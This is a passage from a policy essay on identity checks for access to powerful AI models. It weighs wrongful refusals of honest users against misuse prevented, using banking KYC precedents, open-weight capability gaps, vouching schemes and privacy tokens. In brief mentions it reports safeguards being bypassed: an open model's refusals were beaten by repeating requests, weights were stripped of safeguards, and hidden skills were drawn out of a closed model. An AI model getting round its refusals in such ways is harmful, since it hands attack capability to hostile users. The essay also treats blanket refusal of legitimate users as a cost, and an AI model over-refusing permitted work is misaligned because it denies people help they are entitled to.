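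In December 2023 Nigeria's central bank tightened the rules by ordering that every account, including those in the lowest tier, carry either a NIN or the biometric number that banks issue. It told banks to block accounts without one from March 2024. The central bank had created the lowest tier for people with no official identity, who can no longer use it. In April 2024, regulators stopped OPay, Moniepoint and two other firms from signing up new customers for about a month, and the financial crimes agency froze more than 1,100 accounts over suspected illegal currency trading. Officials did not show that lightly checked accounts were the main problem.

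The analyst in Lagos can open a small bank account with the paper slip that an AI company may reject, because a Nigerian bank can confirm her ID number electronically.

India offers clearer evidence of abuse. Since 2014 the government has promoted basic accounts that need no minimum balance, and people without standard documents can open a restricted version. In November 2016 it abolished the two largest banknotes and gave people until the end of the year to deposit them. Within a month the money in these basic accounts rose from about 456 billion rupees to 743 billion. Some of this was poor families' savings, but officials suspected that people with untaxed cash were paying account holders to deposit it for them. The Reserve Bank of India responded by limiting withdrawals to 10,000 rupees a month, or 5,000 for accounts with only light checks. The limits on each account made the practice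 slow and laborious but did not prevent it, because rich people could borrow many accounts.

### Cheaper checks

India also made the full check cheaper. With electronic KYC, a customer gives a bank an Aadhaar number and either a fingerprint or a code texted to their phone. The Aadhaar authority then sends the bank the customer's name, address, birth date and photograph from its register. The bank doesn't photocopy any documents, and a forged card is useless because the bank relies on the register instead.

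Estimates of the saving vary widely. A widely repeated one is that the cost per customer fell from $23 to 15 cents, while a 2023 World Bank paper for the G20 gave a fall from 12 cents to 6. The larger estimate presumably includes staff time, visits and paper storage, and the smaller one only part of the process. If the true saving is close to the larger estimate, banks have less reason for de-risking, since even a customer who brings in a dollar a year would be worth checking.

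Electronic KYC also led to abuses. In the best-documented case, the phone operator Airtel was using Aadhaar to re-verify its subscribers in 2017, and its banking arm opened accounts for more than two million of them without their informed consent. Government cooking-gas subsidies then went into accounts that the owners did not know they had. The Aadhaar authority suspended Airtel's access, and the Reserve Bank fined its bank. In 2018 India's Supreme Court struck down the provision that let private companies use Aadhaar checks, but parliament restored a voluntary version for banks and phone companies in 2019.

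Some nominees also pass the check, because their fingerprints are their own. Indian authorities reported in 2024 that they had frozen about 450,000 accounts that fraudsters were using to move stolen money. Many of these accounts presumably belonged to real people who had lent or sold them. Accounts that customers open remotely with only a texted code can hold no more than 100,000 rupees, and the bank must complete the full check within a year or close them.

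### Accounts for refugees

Germany accepted other documents from customers who had no passport. As refugees arrived in 2015, its financial regulator, BaFin, told banks that they could open accounts for refugees who had a photo document from a German immigration office. Since June 2016, German law has given everyone lawfully in the EU, including asylum seekers, a right to a basic account. Also in 2016, the European Banking Authority advised banks that they could limit an asylum seeker's account instead of refusing the customer if the papers left some doubt.

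The weakness was in how Germany issued the papers. In 2015 some asylum seekers registered in several towns under different names, and police in the Braunschweig area investigated about 300 suspected cases of people claiming benefits more than once. Anis Amri, who killed 12 people in Berlin in December 2016, had used at least 14 identities. Germany responded in 2016 by beginning to issue a standard arrival certificate backed by fingerprints and a national database, and refugees kept their right to an account. The Sudanese microbiologist in Kampala has a similar government card, and an AI company could take the same approach by checking how Uganda issues it.

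### New rules in 2025

FATF accepted some of the criticism. In February 2025 it revised its standards to require countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. Previously, countries could choose whether to allow them. It also changed the requirement that measures be "commensurate" with risk to "proportionate", and made clear that signing up remotely does not automatically make a customer high-risk if the firm has suitable safeguards. In June it published guidance on serving excluded customers.

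It is too early to know whether banks have become more willing to serve small customers, or whether criminals are using the simpler checks. The effect may be modest, because national regulators still decide the fines. A bank that fears a $100 million penalty still has much the same reason to drop 100 small customers, unless its supervisor makes clear that it won't punish honest mistakes on low-risk accounts.

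### A balance limit for an exploit

Tiering works for money because harm usually grows with the amount. With a $200 limit, a criminal who wanted to hold $1 million in Nigeria's lowest tier would need 5,000 accounts and would have to find and pay a nominee for each one. The bank doesn't have to know whether a particular customer is honest, because a mistake costs at most a small sum.

The protection is incomplete even in finance. A limit on the balance does little if the money leaves as fast as it arrives, so many tiers also limit how much can pass through. Officials take small transfers seriously because terrorist attacks can be cheap. FATF also doesn't let countries simplify the checks meant to stop the financing of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, however small the payment, so finance has no tiers in the area closest to the worst fears about AI.

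Some kinds of AI misuse do more harm with more use. If each lightly checked account had been limited to 1,000 exchanges, the operators of the largest campaign to copy Claude would have needed about 151,000 accounts. A usage limit would protect against this kind of misuse about as well as a balance limit protects a bank.

A ransomware gang, however, needs only one exploit, which it can use on every vulnerable server it finds. If an AI company let unverified users ask only one cybersecurity question a month, the limit would mainly hurt the hospital engineer, who has to test several machines and ask again when the first attempt fails. Limiting the number of questions is therefore not equivalent to the $200 balance.

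A company could instead limit the kind of help it gives, for example by supplying exploits only for flaws that most servers have already patched. This is a rough limit on harm, and it is far harder to set than a limit on an account balance, because a bank can see that an account holds 300,000 naira while an AI company has to guess how many servers still run an old version of PHP.

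## When is shutting out honest users worth the misuse it prevents?

If an AI company has no limit that works like a bank's balance cap, it has to weigh the misuse an identity check prevents against the harm to honest people the check turns away. Nobody publishes the numbers for this comparison, but invented numbers can still show which inputs matter most.

### Four thousand refusals

Suppose 10,000 people in a country with a weak ID system apply to use a model that writes exploits, and ten of them are hostile. An identity check refuses 40% of the honest applicants because their papers are worn, expired or of the wrong kind. It also refuses five of the hostile applicants, but half of those five get the same kind of help elsewhere, for example from a reseller or an open-weight model.

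The check then shuts out 3,996 honest people and stops 2.5 hostile ones, or about 1,600 honest people for each hostile user. In a country with strong ID, the same check might refuse only 3% of honest applicants. It would shut out about 300 of them and still stop 2.5 hostile users, or about 120 honest people for each hostile user.

A ratio of 1,600 to one doesn't prove that the check is a bad idea. Airport staff search far more than 1,600 innocent passengers for every weapon they find, and most people accept this because a search takes a minute and a bomb can kill hundreds. The size of each loss matters as well as the number of people. A check is worth having if the number of hostile users it stops, times the harm each would have done, is greater than the number of honest users it refuses, times the loss to each. As a formula:

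A × c × (1 − s) × H > B × w × L

A is the number of hostile applicants, c is the share of them that the check refuses, and s is the share of those who find an equivalent elsewhere. B is the number of honest applicants and w is the share that the check wrongly refuses. H is the extra harm that an average hostile user does with the tool, and L is what an average honest person loses by not having it. The check breaks even when:

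H ÷ L = (B × w) ÷ (A × c × (1 − s))

In the example, the right-hand side is 3,996 ÷ 2.5, or about 1,600. If a wrongful refusal costs $500 on average, the check is worthwhile only if each hostile user it stops would have done more than about $800,000 of extra damage. A ransomware attack on a hospital can easily cost that much. But H counts only the extra damage, so a gang that would have got into the hospital anyway with a fake email adds little to it.

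### Changing one number at a time

Each row of the table changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Honest people refused | Hostile users stopped | Refused per user stopped | Break-even harm per hostile user, at $500 a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,996 | 2.5 | 1,600 | $800,000 |
| Check refuses 3% of honest applicants | 300 | 2.5 | 120 | $60,000 |
| 100 hostile applicants, not 10 | 3,960 | 25 | 160 | $80,000 |
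| 1 hostile applicant, not 10 | 4,000 | 0.25 | 16,000 | $8 million |
| 90% of refused hostile users find another way | 3,996 | 0.5 | 8,000 | $4 million |
| Half of refused honest users also find another way | 1,998 | 2.5 | 800 | $400,000 |

The number of hostile applicants is the hardest figure to estimate, because a company sees only the ones it catches. If its estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, so is its answer. A company might defend a harsher result in a weak-ID country by arguing that more attackers live there, but that country would need about 13 times as many hostile applicants for the check to break even on the same terms as in the strong-ID country. Attackers can also apply from whichever country is cheapest, so being strict with one country's honest applicants may not even stop that country's criminals.

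An average can also hide a bad decision to tighten the rules. Suppose the company starts refusing scuffed cards, which raises the share of hostile applicants it refuses from 50% to 70% and the share of honest ones from 40% to 60%. The average rises only from 1,600 to about 1,700 honest people refused per hostile user refused. But the new rule shuts out 1,998 more honest people for each additional hostile user it stops, and the company should ask whether that is worth it.

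The dollar value assigned to each refusal is the weakest part of the example. It could be too high, because many applicants are students or just curious, and some will pass the check next month with a new passport. It could also be far too low, because some of the people refused would have used the tool to stop an attack.

Comparing the number of break-ins prevented and caused avoids the need for dollar estimates. If each hostile user would have carried out four successful break-ins, stopping 2.5 hostile users prevents ten break-ins. The check also refuses about 4,000 honest people. If more than one in 400 of them would have used the tool to prevent a break-in, the check causes more break-ins than it prevents. In the strong-ID country, the threshold would be one in 30. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the work behind the idea of differential access, warns of an "offensive overhang", in which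 attackers have capabilities that most defenders lack. Water utilities, schools and clinics are at particular risk because they are attractive targets with little money for security.

### Software flaws and engineered pathogens

A strict check is much easier to justify when a single case of misuse could be catastrophic. Like differential access, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would narrow access as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm grow.

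Suppose an engineered pandemic would cost the world $1 trillion, which is less than Covid-19 did. With the break-even figure still at $800,000, the check would be worth having, even with thousands of wrongful refusals, if the model raised a hostile user's chance of causing such a pandemic by just one in a million.

But people who want to release a pathogen are presumably much rarer than people who want to break into computers. If one applicant in a million is hostile rather than one in a thousand, the break-even harm rises to $800 million, and the model would have to raise the chance by about one in 1,250. Much of the disagreement over strict biology checks is about whether AI helps that much.

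*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices using language models did better on tasks relevant to biosecurity than novices with only the internet, and better than experts. The tasks were done on a computer, and a person who can plan an experiment well may still fail to grow a virus. The study therefore doesn't show how far AI raises the chance of an actual attack.

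A biology check can also be narrower than a cybersecurity check, because few honest scientists need help making a virus more transmissible, while many honest engineers need a working exploit to test a server. If a company checks identity only for the most dangerous biology requests, most scientists never face a check, which shrinks B without admitting more people who want a weapon. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter recommends tiering access by each tool's risk and balancing security against equitable access. If a company instead puts all its specialised biology tools behind one check, the microbiologist in Kampala also loses help with ordinary vaccine research.

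Even severe potential harm doesn't justify shutting out honest users if hostile users can get the same answers elsewhere. In tests the biosecurity group SecureBio reported in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious model refused almost all dangerous biology questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. SecureBio estimated that closed models were only about four months ahead of open-weight models in capability.

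### What anyone can download

Researchers have measured the gap between closed and open-weight models more closely in cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of February 2026 on the short tasks and got as far on the network as a closed model from November 2025. It was therefore four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for the open models AISI tested in 2025.

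AISI warned that open models might not soon repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026, and they seem to have struggled to do so. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, placed a newer Chinese model well below the latest closed ones. By October, open models lagged closed ones by six to seven months, according to *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Identity checks on the strongest models therefore still keep some capabilities from attackers for about half a year.

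The gap is much smaller for some kinds of work. In Z.ai's own tests, its next model, GLM-5.3, beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at building exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per exploit. For the PHP flaw, which has been public since 2016, an identity check probably stops hardly anyone.

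Open-weight models are also cheap, and their safeguards are weak. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 with GLM-5.2. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusals. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that someone with a model's files can also retrain it for harmful uses or delete the code that blocks them, without a company monitoring what they do. Many users lack the skill to do this, but determined attackers may have it.

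Honest users can download the same models, so being refused access harms them less too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. If honest and hostile users switched to open models equally easily, both sides of the formula would shrink together and the break-even ratio would stay the same. Better open models make a check harder to justify only if hostile users switch more readily than honest users do.

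Honest users who are shut out by identity checks probably have more trouble than criminals switching to another model. A bank may forbid its analysts to send details of its systems to a Chinese company's servers, but a criminal has no such rule. The analysts could run a model on their own machines, but that takes expensive chips. An essay on open AI in Africa, published by the think tank Brookings, cites a survey of data scientists on the African platform Zindi. Only 1% had such chips on site and 4% paid to use them in the cloud, while the rest used ordinary laptops or free online tools. One older Nvidia chip cost 75% of a year's average income in Kenya. Paying per question for a hosted model is much cheaper, but the analysts would need a payment card that works abroad, while a gang could use a stolen one.

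### Half a year's head start

With open models six months behind, an identity check mostly delays attackers. The delay is valuable if defenders use it to fix flaws, because the flaws stay fixed after open models catch up. When the large American companies that first received Mythos repair a browser or an operating system, a clinic in Lagos benefits as soon as it installs the update.

Software that only a few local firms use gets no such help. Nobody outside Nigeria is likely to examine the payment system that the analyst in Lagos looks after, so refusing her leaves it as weak after the six months as before. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* (2026), written for people who work on financial services for the poor, finds it unclear whether Anthropic's programme will protect small banks, microfinance lenders and mobile money operators. In July 2024 a ransomware attack on one technology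 supplier cut off payments at nearly 300 small Indian banks, many of them rural. Refusing the security staff of such a supplier does far more than $500 of harm.

Delays for defenders do more harm as attackers get faster. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), cites a security company's finding that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first machine they entered, 65% less time than a year before. The note concludes that governments can't rely only on limiting access to a few tools. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) adds that attackers may favour developing economies because of their weaker defences.

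### Where the losses fall

The countries whose citizens fail identity checks most often are also short of cybersecurity defenders. In 2024, only five of 22 countries in West and Central Africa and ten of 26 in East and Southern Africa had a working computer security incident response team, according to the World Bank (2025).

Attackers in these countries already use AI. allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) cites an INTERPOL assessment, based on information from 36 countries, that found AI in 55% of reported cybercrimes. Reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million. Much of this is probably fraud, since 72% of the countries surveyed reported scam centres, and a scammer can write persuasive messages with an ordinary chatbot. These figures are weak evidence of what attackers would gain from the strongest cybersecurity models. But they show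 that refusing access to defenders in these countries won't keep AI away from the criminals who target them. Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) notes that Anthropic's September threat report included cases from Kenya, Sudan, Mali and two other African countries.

The harms and benefits of a check also fall in different places. Suppose hostile applicants in the weak-ID country attack targets all over the world, and only 2% of their victims are at home. The country bears all 3,996 wrongful refusals but gets only a fiftieth of the protection. Counting only that share, the check refuses about 80,000 honest people for each hostile user stopped. The country also gains from checks elsewhere, which stop foreigners who would have attacked it. But a country with strong ID gains from those too, and far fewer of its own people are wrongly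 refused.

An engineered pathogen would change this trade-off because it would spread beyond the country where someone released it. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, argues that gaps in health care leave poorer countries especially vulnerable. Those countries therefore have a strong interest in strict controls on dangerous biology models, even if the controls turn away some of their own scientists. NTI urges them to press for strict rules in the countries where companies build the models, but few are ready to do so. Of 141 "Global South" countries that NTI examined in Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere, 27% had a national AI strategy, and none of those strategies mentioned biosecurity.

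### Strict checks, open models or a seat at the table

Safety researchers who favour strict checks have a good argument that a company can admit a wrongly refused scientist next month, but nobody can recall a model's files after people have downloaded them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cautions that the absence of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, told The Next Web that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly, because hospitals can't change tactics in a week as ransomware crews can. In biology, *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that software can't reliably predict which designs are dangerous, so companies should verify users and monitor their behaviour instead of relying on filters. The argument for strict checks is weaker where refusals are hard to reverse. The exile in San José whose government won't renew her passport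 may still be failing the check next year, and a hospital under attack may not be able to wait a month.

Some African and other writers see open models as the fairer route. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, writes that African developers choose models on practical grounds of affordability, access and agency. Giandana Gigena (2026), writing for the digital rights group Access Now, makes a similar case in *Openness in AI development*. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that a UN scientific panel advised in November that countries can adapt open-weight models to local needs and needn't depend on frontier models. Users also keep a model they have downloaded, whereas the June 2026 order took Fable 5 away from everyone overnight. Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, reported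 that while the order was in force, China's top diplomat called for a global organisation for AI cooperation and the G7 discussed limiting American models to "trusted partners".

Open models do not make their users independent, though. Brookings' essay points out that developers alone decide what to release and to whom, and Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. A country that relies on open models also stays about half a year behind on cybersecurity, and attackers everywhere get the same models on the same day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some models could enable serious misuse if their developers publish the weights, while others could concentrate a great deal of power if they don't. That supports open release for most models and strict checks for a few, which is also roughly what the break-even condition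 implies.

A third group of writers is concerned with who sets the limits on access more than with where those limits fall. In Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*, the Indonesian writer Tuhu Nugraha objects that poorer countries inherit risks from systems whose limits others have set, with less warning and less time to prepare. He wants them to bargain together and share early warnings. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) advises countries outside the United States and China to negotiate as a group, because AI companies need their trust as customers and don't want a worldwide disruption either. It considers siding with one superpower less reliable, since an alliance doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) proposes pairing wider access with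 safety assurances, to meet the security concerns of the countries that build the models.

The formula gives this view some support. An AI company, like a bank deciding whether to keep its small customers, has strong reason to count H carefully and little reason to count L. A government that had to answer for 4,000 refused engineers would press the company to count both. But some of those governments cancel critics' passports, and they would probably treat critics as hostile users too. Countries could safely help set the acceptable rate of wrongful refusals and check that companies meet it, without learning who had applied.

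## What could stand in for a passport, a phone number or a bank account?

An AI company can keep its identity check and turn away fewer honest people by accepting other kinds of evidence. A good substitute would admit people whom current checks wrongly refuse, such as the analyst in Lagos, the microbiologist in Kampala and the exile in San José. It would also be hard to abuse and would not let a hostile government learn who had applied. No available substitute does well on all three tests.

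### A university's word

*Know Your Scientist* contains a detailed plan for vouching, written for AI tools that design proteins and genomes. Researchers apply through the institution they work for, such as a university, which confirms who they are and what they want the tool for, and takes responsibility for both. The company or laboratory that runs the tool (the host) keeps a list of institutions it trusts and opens accounts for researchers they vouch for.

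The host also runs software that compares each of the tool's designs with known pathogens and can hold back a suspicious one until a person has reviewed it. Developing an influenza vaccine naturally produces sequences that resemble influenza, so a reviewer would let that work continue. The reviewer would ask harder questions if the same sequence came from someone who had claimed to study mitochondria. Over the following months, the host watches for smaller oddities that add up, and a person has to approve any suspension.

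Vouching by an employer suits people whose ID AI companies don't accept, because the employer has already examined it. A Ugandan university, for example, is familiar with Ugandan refugee cards. The university can also pay for the account and provide the login, so its staff don't need their own bank card or phone number. Employers can't currently vouch for individual applicants, because Anthropic doesn't accept student cards or employee badges as proof of identity.

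*Know Your Scientist* reports no test of the plan, but cites as a precedent the US programme that controls laboratories holding dangerous pathogens. Each laboratory registers, names a responsible official and decides who may handle the material. The Justice Department also checks each of those people, so the government doesn't rely on the laboratory's word alone. Congress added the personal checks after the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had sent them, but the scientist died before any trial.

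### Which universities would qualify?

The host chooses its own signs of a trustworthy institution and can ask for more when a tool is riskier. *Know Your Scientist* suggests looking for a biosafety committee (a panel that reviews hazardous laboratory work), research funded by the US government under its oversight rules, a good compliance record, and an existing relationship with the host.

Makerere University in Kampala, the Kenya Medical Research Institute and the icddr,b research centre in Dhaka would probably pass, since all have run American-funded studies for decades. A provincial university whose microbiologists rely on a small grant from their own government would have trouble passing. It could set up a biosafety committee by itself, but it has no American grant and no dealings with the host. It also can't build a record of using such tools safely until somebody lets it use them.

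American funding can stop for reasons unrelated to safety. In May 2025 the National Institutes of Health stopped making new awards that passed money on to foreign partners while it rewrote its rules. A biosafety committee is a fairer sign, but a host in California can't easily tell whether the committee ever meets. Often no authority could confirm that it does, since 94% of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research, according to the 2021 Global Health Security Index. The host could instead ask for the committee's minutes and an example of a project it had changed or refused.

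Institutions may also sponsor outsiders, which might help the microbiologist if she has no job. But an institution that repeatedly vouches for bad users could lose access for all its staff. Suppose losing access would cost a university $2 million, and sponsoring her carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing that. The expected cost is then $2,000, and she may bring in nothing. A cautious legal office would refuse, much as banks dropped small customers.

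The plan would count that refusal against her, because it treats an institution's unwillingness to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. It also proposes that hosts share lists of people they have banned. Sharing them would stop a dangerous user from moving to another tool, but one mistaken entry could shut an honest scientist out everywhere, and the plan leaves appeals to each host.

### Does banking show that the friction is tolerable?

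*Know Your Scientist* argues that researchers will tolerate these checks because bank customers do. Banks verify every customer, and payment systems still handle enormous numbers of transactions worldwide.

Payment volume counts only the people who got through, and in the South Pacific it rose even while foreign banks were leaving. *Know Your Scientist* adds that authorities design these controls to be proportionate to risk, but the banks that dropped whole groups of customers did not apply them that way.

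The claim is fair for a salaried researcher at a large university, who already fills in forms for grants and laboratory work and would find one more little trouble. *Know Your Scientist* also makes a better argument, which doesn't depend on banks. A protein design does nothing until someone makes and tests it, which usually takes a laboratory, so most people with a real use for the tool already belong to an institution. This argument doesn't apply to cybersecurity, where someone with a laptop and no employer can find a serious flaw.

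### India's introducers

India had to register people without papers when it built Aadhaar, its national ID system. Under the *Aadhaar (Enrolment and Update) Regulations, 2016*, issued by UIDAI, the authority that runs the system, local registrars name introducers in advance to vouch for them. Introducers can be teachers, doctors, postmen, village health workers, elected councillors or staff of local charities. The introducer checks the details on the applicant's form, adds their own name and Aadhaar number, and signs or gives a thumbprint. UIDAI's *Handbook for Ecosystem Partners* tells introducers to confirm only people they know, and to prove their own identity biometrically when they do.

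The applicant then gives ten fingerprints and scans of both irises, which UIDAI compares with those of everyone already enrolled. A corrupt introducer might get someone a number in a false name, but shouldn't be able to get the same person a second one. The record includes the introducer's number, so investigators can find everyone the introducer vouched for.

Hardly anyone got an Aadhaar number by having an introducer vouch for them. Business Standard reported that by early 2014, about 3,700 introducers had vouched for 210,000 of the 576 million people with a number. The Wire's *Most Aadhar Cards Issued to Those Who Already Have IDs* put the figure at 219,000 out of 835 million, or 0.03%, in 2015. So introducers accounted for about 9,000 of the 259 million numbers issued between the two counts. HuffPost India (2015) concluded that for nearly all holders, Aadhaar was a third identity document.

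Perhaps few people needed an introducer, or perhaps few could find one, since India had about one for every 350,000 residents. UIDAI did not know how many people had applied this way, so nobody knows how many it turned down. An AI company that appointed introducers would need to have enough of them within reach of applicants and to count applications as well as approvals.

### Colleagues, national teams and the refugee agency

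Cybersecurity already has a form of vouching. A team that wants to join FIRST, the association whose full members Anthropic accepts as reputable, needs existing members to sponsor it, and a sponsor visits the team. A Nigerian security association could do the same for individuals. Two members who have worked with the analyst in Lagos could confirm her job, and the AI company would not need to see her NIN slip. But professional networks can shut out whole countries, as FIRST did when it suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

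Many governments run a computer emergency team, which knows who looks after security at the country's banks and power companies. AI companies have begun to give such bodies access to their models for those bodies' own work. India's team, CERT-In, received Claude Mythos in November, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026), and officials said they would test it slowly. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

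Using national teams to vouch for other people would be a further step, but many African countries, where it would matter most, have no working team. National teams also belong to governments. India's team, CERT-In, has ordered VPN providers there to keep customers' names and addresses for at least five years. A critic of the government would be unwise to apply through such a team, and an official could use it to approve state hackers.

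For refugees, the UN refugee agency can confirm identity when the home government won't. Its staff interview people, photograph them, usually record their fingerprints or irises, and issue a certificate. When Uganda and the agency rechecked refugees there in 2018, they confirmed about 1.1 million of the 1.4 million registered, which shows that the records had been unreliable and that biometrics could correct them. An AI company could ask the agency to confirm a certificate, with the applicant's consent, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes such an arrangement. Confirmation would establish who the microbiologist is but would not give her the institutional affiliation that the biology programmes require.

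Refugee records can also reach the government the refugees fled. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Bangladesh had given Myanmar details of at least 830,000 Rohingya refugees, which it had collected jointly with the UN refugee agency. The agency replied that it had asked for consent, but most of the refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed did not know their details would go to Myanmar.

### Fooled, bribed or threatened

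An honest sponsor can unknowingly vouch for an impostor. Sergey Cherkasov, the Russian officer who lived as a Brazilian, won an internship at the International Criminal Court in 2022 before Dutch officials turned him back. Eugene Finkel, who had taught him at Johns Hopkins, later said he had written Cherkasov a strong letter of recommendation.

Some sponsors sell their endorsements. In 2019 US prosecutors charged coaches at Yale, Georgetown and other universities with accepting bribes to certify applicants as athletes. In 2001 UN investigators found that a ring in Nairobi, which included staff of the UN refugee agency, had made refugees pay for resettlement. Some sponsors would also sell letters that gave access to the strongest hacking models.

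Governments can also take over the sponsor. In August 2023 Nicaragua seized the Central American University, a Jesuit institution in Managua where students had organised protests. An AI company that trusted the university's letters in July would have had to notice the change of management by September. The new management could have vouched for an intelligence officer and refused anyone the government disliked. *Know Your Scientist* concedes that a well-resourced state can also set up front institutions.

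Requiring two sponsors makes bribery less likely to work if the sponsors are independent. Suppose one sponsor in 20 would sign for money. Someone who tried to bribe two at random would succeed one time in 400, but would succeed one time in 20 if both answered to the same ministry and made the same decision. The rule also shuts out more honest applicants. If they have a 60% chance of finding each sponsor, only 36% will find both.

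A university that would lose its own access over one bad signature will sponsor nobody, but without any penalty some sponsors will sell their signatures. An AI company could limit each sponsor to 20 names, recheck a few at random, and withdraw the right to vouch after a serious failure but leave the sponsor's own account open. The exile in San José should have sponsors who work outside Nicaragua and have no relatives there whom officials could threaten.

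### A weaker model that anyone can use

A company can also let people use a weaker model without proving anything about themselves. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the lowest tier is for learning, and anonymous use is acceptable because developers limit what the model can do. An independent body would rate each system on its capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier, so a developer couldn't get a powerful model into the lowest tier by labelling it educational.

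Anthropic's public models work somewhat like this. Their safeguards block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). But Anthropic tells customers they don't need special approval to review code, patch known flaws or sort security alerts. The analyst in Lagos can do all of that today if she can open an account, though she can't test whether an exploit works against her firm's server.

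The weaker version has to be safe even when a user tries to get around its limits. Safeguards that block requests leave the skill inside the model, which is how the Amazon researchers could bring it out of Fable 5 in June. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to remove the skill. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues attached small modules to the network before training, one for each sensitive field. When a batch of training text concerned virology, the virology module always learned from it, while the rest of the network learned from it only some of the time. A company can then switch the module off for the public and leave it on for approved virologists, without training two models.

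The main test used a model with 800 million parameters and covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language. Switching off a module weakened the model in that field about as much as never training it on the field's text. When the researchers retrained the model on half a million tokens (pieces of words) from the field, it regained less of the knowledge than with methods that try to erase knowledge after training. The results held for models of up to 5 billion parameters, which are still far smaller than frontier models.

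An earlier test on children's stories shows a limit of this method, which is that a model can learn much of what it needs to know about a topic from other text. Roland and colleagues scored models by how far through normal training an ordinary model would have to be to predict a topic equally well. With the module for one topic switched off, the model scored 0.61. A separate model that had never read stories on that topic scored 0.65, because other stories had taught it most of what it needed. Similarly, a model that reads computer code well might work out an exploit for the PHP flaw without having read any security papers. Removal is probably more promising for virology, which overlaps less with everyday text.

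People don't have to apply to use a weaker model, so there are no applications that could expose them to a hostile state. But a weaker model can't help people who need the skills it lacks.

### Proving one fact without a name

Some credentials prove only one fact about a person, such as being over 18. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes one that shows only that a real person is behind a web browser. It builds on the digital identity wallets that EU governments must offer by the end of 2026. A person presents their state credential to an issuer once in a set period and receives a limited number of tokens. The browser uses one token at each website, which checks the issuer's signature and gets no other information from the token.

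The issuer must not be able to recognise the tokens later, so it signs them without seeing them. Suppose it publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret (real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long). The user's token is 9. To hide it, the user picks a random number, 2, and multiplies 9 by 2³. The result, 72, leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 33, and the user sends the 6 to the issuer. The issuer raises 6 to its secret power, 7, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 30. The user halves that to get 15, which is the issuer's signature on 9. Any website can check the signature by cubing 15 and dividing the result, 3,375, by 33, which leaves a remainder of 9. The issuer has seen only 6 and 30, so it can't connect the 9 or the 15 to the person it served.

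Cloudflare and Apple already use tokens of this kind, but to show that a device is genuine or that someone has solved a puzzle. Nobody has yet deployed Porcelli's version. If a government ran the issuer or obtained its records, it could learn who collects tokens and how often, but not where they use them. That is better for a dissident than China's national service, whose operators can connect each code to a person. But a state that cancels passports could also cancel a dissident's credential, which would stop them from collecting more tokens.

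People can also rent out their tokens, and a website can't tell whether the person using a token is its owner. In Idena, an earlier project that tested whether its users were human, people rented their accounts to outside operators. Porcelli proposes capping each person's tokens to limit the damage, but the cap doesn't work yet because EU wallets let people delete their pseudonym and start again with a new one.

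Proof that a user is human isn't enough to justify giving them an exploit. A security association could use the same method to sign tokens that mean "approved professional", and the AI company would never learn the user's name. But the company also couldn't link one user's requests over time, which monitoring depends on. Giving each user a permanent pseudonym for each website would make that possible again, and the company could ban a user without knowing their name. Police would then have to ask the association who the user was, and a hostile government could ask too.

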